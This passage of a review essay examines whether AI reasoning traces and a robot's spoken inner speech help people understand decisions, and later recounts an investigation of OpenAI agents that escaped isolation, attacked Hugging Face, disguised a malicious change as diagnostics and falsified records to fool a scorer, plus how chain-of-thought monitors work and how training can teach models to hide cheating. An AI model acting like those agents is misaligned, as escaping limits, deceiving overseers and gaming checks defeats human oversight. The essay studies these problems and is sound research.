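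Zhou and colleagues and Schröppel both let readers interact with the reasoning, but only Zhou and colleagues found that people checked better, so interaction alone is not enough. One possible reason for the difference is that their web pages reorganised an existing chain, while Schröppel's format needed a much longer one. Another is how much experience readers have with traces. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing errors in traces, points out that mainstream products often hide the intermediate steps, so most users have no established way of inspecting them. Eight of the nine experienced users surveyed for the paper said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. Such users might do better with any format than people reading a trace for the first time.

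Schröppel also cites an experiment by Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2025) with data analysis agents as evidence that showing a trace can improve how people work with a language model. Schröppel doesn't say in the citation whether people's results improved or only their opinions, and Schröppel's own findings show that the two can differ.

Fernandes and colleagues doubt that a better trace is the solution. They propose prompting people for their own answer while the model is still working, for instance with "What do you think?" This makes sense, because someone who already has an answer will notice when the model disagrees, but their experiment offers no support for it. The full-trace group had a button meant to encourage people to form an answer before seeing the model's, and that group did worst. The button didn't require anyone to commit to an answer, so one that did might work better.

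### A small study with a large gain

*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest improvement. It uses language models to estimate how much one member of a network trusts another from the trust ratings members have already given. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions of this kind with and without a model's explanations. With explanations, their accuracy was 28.97% higher and their confidence 24.73% higher.

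The 28.97% figure for accuracy is probably a relative increase, such as a rise from 60% to 77%, because 20 people answering 12 questions can't produce a difference of exactly 28.97 percentage points. That would still be a big improvement.

Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations help users make accurate and confident decisions, but the volunteers who saw explanations may have done better just by copying the model's answer. A step-by-step explanation of an estimate normally includes the estimate, so the volunteers without explanations had much less information unless they also saw the model's answer. In three of the networks the researchers tested, the best models chose the right level of trust for 67% to 88% of pairs, so copying would often have worked. Fernandes and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every group access to the model's answer, and in that comparison the benefit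 of a summary disappeared.

The volunteers also had a harder task than most people who check answers. Working out trust from many interlinked ratings is difficult to do by eye, so an explanation that picks out the relevant ones could help. Researchers could test this by including questions that the model gets wrong. People who use the explanation to check the model's answers should reject some of the wrong ones, while people who copy its answers will get all of those questions wrong.

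### Checking an answer and understanding the agent

None of these tests shows whether people understood why the model gave its answer. The clearest example is Lim and colleagues' study, in which the researchers inserted the errors into the traces themselves. A participant who found one learned something about the text but nothing about how GPT-5 had solved the problem.

In the same study, people could find errors without agreeing on how the reasoning worked. Participants also had to pick the step that led most directly to the final answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For plain steps it was 0.30, even though nearly everyone who named a faulty step in that format chose the right one. Anyone who knows arithmetic can see that 16 divided by 4 isn't 5, but finding out whether that line affected the next one takes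 an experiment on the model. People did little better than guessing when Levy and colleagues tested them on this kind of question.

A reader can also understand a decision without being able to check it. If a trace accurately shows that the model chose option C because a professor recommended it, the reader knows the reason for the answer but still has to find out whether C is correct.

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that traces are "user-facing interface artifacts" and don't reveal a model's thinking. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that the traces they used didn't help people answer questions or judge their own performance. It didn't measure whether the traces were faithful, so they rely on other research, including that of Barez and colleagues, for that part of the conclusion. Even with perfectly faithful traces, people could have got the same scores if they skimmed the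 traces and copied the answers.

The two purposes call for different texts. A manager approving a hotel claim needs the amount, the receipt and the limit, while an engineer who wants to stop the agent from misreading receipts needs to know what caused the error. A short message that quotes the receipt next to the limit would help the manager more than a long trace, but it might not help the engineer at all.

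## Experiments with robots that speak their inner speech aloud

A robot that speaks its inner speech aloud gives people its reasons during a task, when they can still change what it does. Arianna Pipitone, Antonio Chella and colleagues at the University of Palermo have studied this with Pepper, a humanoid robot, mostly by having it set a table with a person. They argue that self-talk makes the robot more transparent, but "transparency" can refer to three different effects:

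- The person learns why the robot hesitated.
- The person trusts the robot more.
- The person sees the robot as more humanlike.

In *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*, Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) proposed that inner speech could raise trust in two ways, by making a robot more transparent and by making it seem more human. If seeming more human raises trust, people could trust a robot more without learning anything about its decisions. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied over 2,000 interactions with language models and found that perceived competence predicted trust but did not predict perceived humanlikeness. Although that study did not involve robots, it is a good reason to measure inner speech's effects on trust and on perceived humanlikeness separately.

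### How the robot generates its self-talk

The design goes back to Chella, Pipitone and colleagues (2020), in *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech*, who based it on psychological models of inner speech. Pipitone and Chella (2021), in *What robots want?*, implemented it with ACT-R, a software framework for modelling human thought that combines stored facts with if-then rules. Suppose someone asks Pepper to put the napkin on the fork, although the rules of etiquette stored in its memory put the napkin on the plate:

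1. Speech recognition picks out the words "place", "napkin", "on" and "fork".
2. A rule produces the sentence "I have to place the napkin on the fork", and Pepper says it aloud.
3. The software takes this sentence back in as if Pepper had heard it, which triggers a question about what the etiquette requires.
4. The software finds no stored fact that puts the napkin on the fork. Pepper says that the position breaks the etiquette, and asks whether the person wants it anyway.
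5. If the person says yes, a rule raises the value the software gives to the action, and Pepper tries to carry it out.

Each sentence goes back in as input for the next step, much as a language model's tokens do.

Later table-setting studies used a simpler version so that everyone would hear the same lines in the same situation. Each event, such as dropping a plate in the wrong place, had a number. The software looked up the sentence stored under that number, then used that sentence to look up the next one.

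People can tell when Pepper is talking to itself because its voice changes in speed and tone and sounds doubled, its lights turn from white to rainbow colours, and it stops gesturing. If someone asks for the knife to go on the wrong side of the plate, Pepper asks itself aloud whether the person doesn't know the rule or is testing it. It then asks the person in its ordinary voice whether they really want to break the rule. If the person says yes, Pepper tells itself "I don't want to disappoint him" and complies. If the person says no, it moves the knife to the correct side and remarks that knives are dangerous but can't hurt a robot.

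### The etiquette experiment

Pipitone and Chella tested the ACT-R version with one participant, who made 30 requests with inner speech switched on and 30 with it switched off. Twenty requests in each set created a conflict. Some broke the etiquette, some asked for an object already on the table, and in others part of the robot wasn't working properly.

| Measure | With inner speech | Without inner speech |
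|---|---|---|
| Successful requests | 26 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Requests the participant judged transparent | 28 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Average time before starting the action | 59 seconds | 4 seconds |

The researchers conclude that inner speech helps the robot resolve conflicts, but only the robot with inner speech could ask the participant what to do. In one conflict, the participant asked for a fork that was already on the table. With inner speech, Pepper pointed this out and asked what the participant wanted, and the participant asked for a glass instead. Without inner speech, Pepper explained why it couldn't do as asked and stopped. A robot that detected the conflict silently and asked the same question might have resolved the conflict just as well, and much faster.

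The scoring also favoured inner speech. The paper defines a request as failed if the robot breaks the rules, but the researchers counted a success when Pepper put the napkin on the fork after asking for confirmation. They counted a failure for the robot without inner speech whether it refused or complied. Counting an agreed exception as a success is defensible, but it makes the two totals hard to compare.

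The participant judged transparency by saying yes or no to whether the robot's behaviour could be reproduced. This is the closest any of the table-setting studies came to measuring whether people learn why the robot hesitated, but it records the participant's belief without testing it. When Pepper handled the fork request without inner speech, the participant judged its behaviour not transparent, even though Pepper had given its reason for stopping. So the answer may depend more on how much of the process the participant heard than on whether they knew the reason.

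Communications of the ACM later reported that Pepper had learned to perform tasks better through self-dialogue. Pipitone and Chella describe no such learning. They list as a limitation that the designers fixed the robot's knowledge in advance and that the robot could not discover new concepts.

### Trust and perceived humanlikeness

In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021), Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues had 27 people set a virtual table on a tablet with the robot Pepper, and gave them questionnaires before and after. Average trust rose from 65.70 to 68.91 out of 100, and ratings of how human, lively and intelligent Pepper seemed also rose. The pandemic prevented the researchers from recruiting a control group, and they acknowledge that the increases could come from simply meeting the robot.

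The full study, *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023), had a control group. In the JANUS paper, Belcamino and colleagues cite it and four other works as evidence that voicing internal reasoning affects how intelligent and alive a robot seems. It is the main support for that claim, because the other four cover topics such as personalised robots for children, or voice pitch and humour, and are not experiments on robot inner speech.

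In the full study, 33 people worked with a robot that voiced both inner and outer speech, and 18 with one that voiced only outer speech. The p-values in the table are for the difference between the two groups' changes.

| Rating | Inner speech, before and after | Outer speech only, before and after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 100) | 65.58 → 74.48 | 67.78 → 76.41 | 0.94 |
| Humanlikeness (1 to 5) | 2.67 → 3.28 | 2.78 → 2.98 | 0.11 |
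| Animacy, or how alive it seems (1 to 5) | 3.20 → 3.76 | 3.46 → 3.51 | 0.02 |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.89 → 4.18 | 4.16 → 4.02 | 0.04 |
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 4.07 → 4.29 | 4.03 → 4.10 | 0.43 |
| Perceived safety (1 to 5) | 3.91 → 3.97 | 3.98 → 3.98 | 0.81 |

Trust rose by almost the same amount in both groups. None of the participants had interacted with a robot in person before, and Pipitone and colleagues suggest that the novelty of meeting one may have raised trust regardless of what Pepper said. They add that little was at stake in setting a table. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed an effect on trust of about 6 points in either direction.

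The effects on animacy and perceived intelligence are tentative. Neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six ratings. The inner-speech group also started lower on both, and afterwards the two groups were only 0.25 and 0.16 points apart. Many people in the control group dropped out after the first questionnaire, and those who stayed were younger and more often male than the inner-speech group. Humanlikeness rose by 0.61 points with inner speech and 0.20 without, which may be a real difference that the study was too small to confirm.

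The trust scores are also hard to reconcile with the preliminary report. If the 33 people were the original 27 plus six more, those six must have given Pepper an average trust score of 99.5 out of 100 afterwards, while their other ratings were ordinary. The researchers may have scored trust differently in the two papers or changed the sample, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Despite this result, Pipitone, Chella and De Caro (2026) write in *Inner Speech for Ethics by Design* that inner speech enhances trust by making the motivations behind an agent's decisions understandable. The controlled study doesn't support this claim, because it found no additional trust and didn't measure whether people understood the motivations.

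### Preparing a surgical table

Pipitone, Cataldo and colleagues (2026), in *The robot and the nurse prepare for surgery*, moved to a task where mistakes matter more. Pepper taught people to lay out instruments for vascular surgery on a tablet. The pilot had two participants, a vascular surgeon and someone with no medical training, and each had one lesson with inner speech and one without.

The software composes the self-talk from an ontology, a structured database of concepts and the relations between them. When a participant touches the suture scissors, the software retrieves their stage of surgery, their purpose and their place on the table, and turns these facts into a sentence. It then looks up concepts in that sentence, such as "suture", and turns the facts it finds into further sentences, until there is nothing left to retrieve.

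Pipitone and colleagues report that inner speech improved the participants' understanding of the instructions, reassured them and made them feel they learned better, and that the size of these effects depended on their expertise. They present these findings as early insights, which is appropriate because the study had only two participants. The two lessons also covered different types of surgery. The inner speech contained the facts that participants were supposed to learn, so it may have helped by giving them more information about the instruments, which a tutor could have told them directly.

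The table shows which of the three effects each study measured.

| Study | People | Learning the robot's reasons | Trust | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etiquette experiment | 1 | Yes-or-no verdict on each request | Not measured | Not measured |
| Preliminary study | 27 | Not measured | Questionnaire | Questionnaire |
| Controlled study | 51 | Not measured | Questionnaire | Questionnaire |
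| Surgical pilot | 2 | Participants' opinions | Participants' opinions | Not a main measure |

None of the studies tested whether people could correctly state the robot's reason or predict what it would do next.

### Separating the reasons from the talking

Besides changing the information people received, the robot with inner speech in the controlled study talked more, used informal language, had a second voice and coloured lights, and often made ironic or sarcastic comments. Any of these differences could make it seem more alive.

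Speech may even protect trust in a malfunctioning robot. *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) reports two online experiments in which 227 people watched videos of a robot whose gaze was either normal or faulty. When the robot also spoke, the fault made no clear difference to trust. When the researchers repeated the experiment without speech, people trusted the faulty robot less. The researchers suspect that speech makes a robot seem more intelligent, which is one of the two effects found in the controlled study of inner speech. Comparing two separate experiments gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning people to a silent or a speaking robot, but the result shows why inner speech needs to be compared with other speech.

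Studies of small talk offer a model for testing inner speech. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), people assembled pipes with a robot that either spoke only about the task or also made small talk. A similar study of inner speech would have to control how much the robot says. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a robot designed to disclose more about itself spoke 745 words on average, while a more reserved version spoke 610, though both took about the same number of turns.

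A better test of inner speech could use four versions of the knife request. In each, the robot finally asks, "Do you really want the knife on the left?"

| Version | What the robot says before the question |
|---|---|
| Question only | Nothing |
| Self-talk with a reason | "The knife goes on the right of the plate." |
| Self-talk without a reason | "I have set quite a few tables this week." |
| Reason addressed to the person | "The knife goes on the right of the plate," in its ordinary voice |

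The two self-talk sentences have the same number of words. If both raised trust equally, the stated reason would not be the cause. The last version would show whether it matters that the robot appears to be talking to itself. Researchers could then ask people to predict how the robot would respond if asked to put the fork on the wrong side. Repeating the sessions over several weeks would show how much of any effect is due to novelty.

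### Whether the spoken reasons are the real ones

In the ACT-R version, an engineer can check Pepper's self-talk against the rules that produced it. When Pepper says that a position breaks the etiquette, the statement corresponds to a failed search for a matching fact, and this failure causes the robot to hesitate. The engineer could test this by adding a fact that allows napkins on forks and checking that the hesitation disappears. Other lines match the rules more loosely, such as "I prefer to follow your desire", which describes a rule that raised a number.

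The simplified version is less faithful, although its sentences do affect what happens next. The software uses each sentence only as a key for looking up the next one. If the researchers replaced "I don't want to disappoint him" with a random string everywhere it appears in the memory, Pepper would say the string and then place the knife as before, because nothing in the lookup represents disappointment. As with the Catalan numbers shifted by ten, the text's causal role doesn't depend on what a listener takes it to mean. People in the controlled study were therefore partly rating a script written by the researchers.

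No one can find the cause of a language model's sentence in a list of rules. Belcamino and colleagues warn that when a model generates its decision and its explanation together, the explanation can become a fluent rationalisation that doesn't match what the system retrieved or checked. JANUS, which extends the prototype in *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance* (2025), separates the decision from the explanation and normally keeps its inner speech from the user. The researchers tested the text without a physical robot, and note that timing and tone of voice also affect how people judge a robot's explanations. They think text used for control would probably need translating before people see it, though translation could change the stated reason.

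Suppose a language model writes a table-setting robot's self-talk but sees only the request and the etiquette rules. If the robot stops because its arm has overheated, and the request also breaks a rule, the robot might say that it is worried about etiquette. The person would hear a sensible reason and might find the robot thoughtful, but would be wrong about why it stopped. Repeating the request after the arm had cooled would reveal the mistake, because the robot would no longer stop.

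## Evidence from systems in use

### What users see

Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-20b, can read its raw trace. Commercial products often show less. GPT-5's users, for example, see only summaries of its reasoning, so they and its developer may read quite different texts about the same decision.

Commercial secrecy can limit how much of an agent's raw reasoning the public sees. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outside investigators read more than a thousand raw traces from its agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI let them publish only thirty raw excerpts, to protect its intellectual property, and that they paraphrased others. Raw traces can be valuable to competitors. Small models that Bhambri and colleagues trained on DeepSeek R1's traces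 mostly did better than those trained on summaries of the same traces.

In one episode from the investigation, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private project at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and labelled it as routine diagnostics. The investigators had a language model summarise the episode from the agent's records. They considered the summary "substantially misleading" because it didn't make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second model then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators didn't see either model lie outright, but a security engineer who read only the summary could have missed that the agent had acted maliciously.

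This is a single case, and the summary was for investigators, not a product's users. Researchers could measure what product summaries lose by using traces like those Young collected, many of which mention a hint that the answer leaves out. They could run each trace through a product's summarizer and count how many summaries still mention the hint. They can't measure this loss from the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, because its summaries and full traces came from different models.

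### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An automated scorer marks the attempt. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They had over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that combined an agent's recorded actions with its raw trace.

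The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the scorer worked, more than by a wish to steal answers. They had a language model tag the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives. The model tagged 97 agents with an interest in the scorer, 89 with an interest in solutions or other agents' past attempts, and 21 with a wish to help other agents. When limited to one main motive per agent, it tagged about 60% with the scorer and about 30% with solutions or past attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these tags carefully. They also think the two main motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might have wanted to see past attempts for reasons other than copying a solution.

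The agents' actions make the conclusion more credible. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task, yet they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. They did this, according to their traces and messages, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have got perfect scores just by submitting the flags. Someone with only the scorer's code and a list of the agents' actions would have found this behaviour baffling. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to collect information about the scorer for others, which is hard to explain if they only wanted answers for themselves.

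However, these choices are better evidence about the agents' overall project than about the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting.

The investigation's findings rest on different kinds of evidence, and some are much firmer than others:

| Finding | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Messages and recorded actions | Strong, because the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board |
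| Agents often knew the attack was outside their task | Statements in traces | Strong that this happened, but the search covered only 10 to 30 transcripts |
| The main aim was to learn about the scorer | Tagged transcripts, along with choices that fit this aim | Moderate |
| Agents rarely tried to avoid detection by people | Few statements in traces about doing so | Weak |

OpenAI first gave a different motive, reporting that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The tags suggest that both motives were common, so the later finding changes the emphasis more than it contradicts the first account. But the emphasis affects what a developer should fix. If agents want answers, the developer should guard the answers better, and if they are worried about the scorer, the developer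 should also tell them how it works and remove the tasks that can't be solved in the intended way. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are of this kind.

An experiment could test the second explanation by rerunning the same agents in a secure environment, telling half of them that the scorer checks only the flag, and measuring whether those agents try less often to deceive it. The investigators couldn't do this because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated. The finding about motive therefore lacks the kind of causal test that researchers run by adding a hint to a prompt or editing a trace.

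### When traces and actions disagree

The traces were sometimes more reliable than the record of actions. Agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts learned to falsify the results of their own commands. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such a false record. The ones the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, which the agents discussed openly in their traces. The agents didn't seem interested in altering the traces themselves, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on the content of their traces. The agents may also have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

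In other cases, the actions revealed more than the traces. Searches of the transcripts found only rare and weak reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, but the agent seems to have chosen a label for the malicious change that would make it look harmless. Someone who searched only for stated intentions would probably have missed this. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and what it did to conceal this. Traces are especially helpful for the first rating, because actions alone often don't show what an agent knew, but rating concealment requires looking at the actions as well.

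As in Young's hint tests, the results depended on the criteria. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%.

Traces can also be difficult to read without their context. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' reasoning meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Many of the published excerpts leave out words a reader would expect, as condensed inner speech does. One agent justified continuing the attack by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a comment on *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, an earlier OpenAI post, a LessWrong reader pointed out that one of the company's models had also dropped common words such as "the" and "is". The reader found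 its trace mostly coherent but a bit difficult to follow.

### How much a reader can check

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so nobody could read them all. The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This work cost about $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately, though they saw no case of this.

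The excerpts quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* are not a random sample. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, one of the investigators explained that they were more likely to look at moments when agents had made large advances. A commenter argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and controlled access to the evidence. The investigators disclose these conditions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

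The investigation is good evidence that traces sometimes contain reasons that would be very hard to work out from actions alone, such as the false belief about the scorer. It can't show how often traces mislead, because the investigators would need to know the real reason for each decision, and they couldn't distinguish an agent that omitted its real reason from one that never had that reason. They also selected transcripts of agents that used the message board, so even an accurate rate might not apply to ordinary work.

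### Debugging from traces

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees used an internal model designed for long tasks and saw failures that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests, improve the model's training and monitor whole sequences of actions. It also gave users more visibility into what the model was doing before it restored limited access. The case shows how developers can learn from failures in use, but the paper doesn't distinguish between what they learned from the model's reasoning traces and what they learned by watching its actions.

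A field study could test whether traces help engineers repair an agent by giving some engineers only the agent's actions and others both the actions and the traces, then checking whether their repairs work on new cases. Suppose an expenses agent misreads a receipt and sends a valid hotel claim to a manager. An engineer who finds the wrong figure in the trace can improve how the agent reads receipts. If the trace instead gives a false reason, such as an unclear hotel policy, the engineer may rewrite the policy, and the agent will make the same mistake on the next blurred receipt. A repair that works on new cases is therefore better evidence that the trace helped than an engineer's opinion that it did.

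### Monitorability

Developers increasingly use software to read traces while agents work. Korbak and colleagues argued that because today's models reason in human language, a monitor can search their traces for signs of intent to misbehave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) counts what monitors can detect from a model's actions, as well as from its trace, toward monitorability. If two models cheat and only one mentions it in its trace, that model is more monitorable.

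A trace can be very useful to a monitor without helping a person understand an agent's decision. Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 traces in a day, and in 20 of them an agent falsifies a record. A monitor catches 18 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which is about 100 traces. Staff now have about 118 traces to check instead of 100,000, though about 85% of the alerts are false. But an alert labeled "possible falsified record" doesn't explain why the agent did it, and the customer whose claim the agent handled learns nothing from it.

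The monitor might not need a trace that people can read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model score a trace's legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The paper suggests future work on whether AI monitors can understand traces that people can't. If they can, a trace might remain monitorable after it stops being useful to human readers.

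OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller model reasoning at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and be easier to monitor, but needs extra computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Asking the model follow-up questions and monitoring the resulting traces also helped. OpenAI has since released many of its tests and says it hopes other developers will use them to report how monitorability changes over time.

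Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI mainly monitored its internal use of advanced models and its largest training runs. It then extended monitoring to more of the work in which models use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, in the new system, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the model.

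OpenAI later replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a separate incident in September, a model reached the internet during training. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

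These results suggest that monitoring can give people time to intervene. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI had expanded its monitors in response to the incident being replayed. Neither result shows how much the traces contributed, since the monitors also used internal activity and recorded actions. OpenAI could measure this by running the monitors with and without the traces and comparing how many incidents they catch at the same false-alarm rate.

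### Training pressure on traces

If a developer penalises evidence of cheating in traces during training, a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. In an invented example, a model that can't complete its task honestly gets 10 points for passing and loses 15 if a grader sees cheating in its trace.

| What the model does | Points for passing | Penalty | Total |
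|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that it can't do the task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 10 | −15 | −5 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so it favours a model that cheats without saying so in its trace. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything. Its traces will look better to the developer, but its behaviour will be just as bad and harder to detect.

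METR's experiments suggest that a model can't easily leave out steps it needs to write down, but it could still give an innocent reason for them, such as the dream in METR's example.

Different kinds of training on traces create different incentives. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the Hugging Face investigation argued that a separate training phase that rewarded only readable reasoning would not conflict with a reward for completing tasks. That seems less risky than penalising any mention of cheating. However, a grader that can't see the model's computation might reward a clear but false trace as much as a clear and accurate one. A company that shows raw traces to customers also has a temptation to train them to be tidy and polite, which is an argument for giving customers a separate summary instead of training the trace.

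OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 for the stage of training that uses rewards. The guidelines recommend that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. They also recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which would help future investigators.

Keeping reasoning traces away from graders is difficult. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally scored the traces of some of its recent models during training, and it investigated whether this had made those models harder to monitor. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's evidence that it had not in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed with the analysis. Accidental exposure may therefore do little harm in some cases, but the amount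 and kind of grading probably matter.

Monitorability may also fall for other reasons. OpenAI's earlier study found that training with rewards, at the scale then in use, didn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how often Astra's traces omit something important in ordinary use. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, but still concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its trace.

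Changes in architecture could reduce monitorability even if nobody ever graded a trace. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing a token. This lets the model carry out more steps that each depend on the last before it has to write anything down. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

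OpenAI has also invited outside researchers to test how well its monitoring works. In November 2026, it agreed to let a team of six from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, work inside the company for four months. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the claims the team will assess is that developers could detect the reasoning of a model that was working against them. Apollo will publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.
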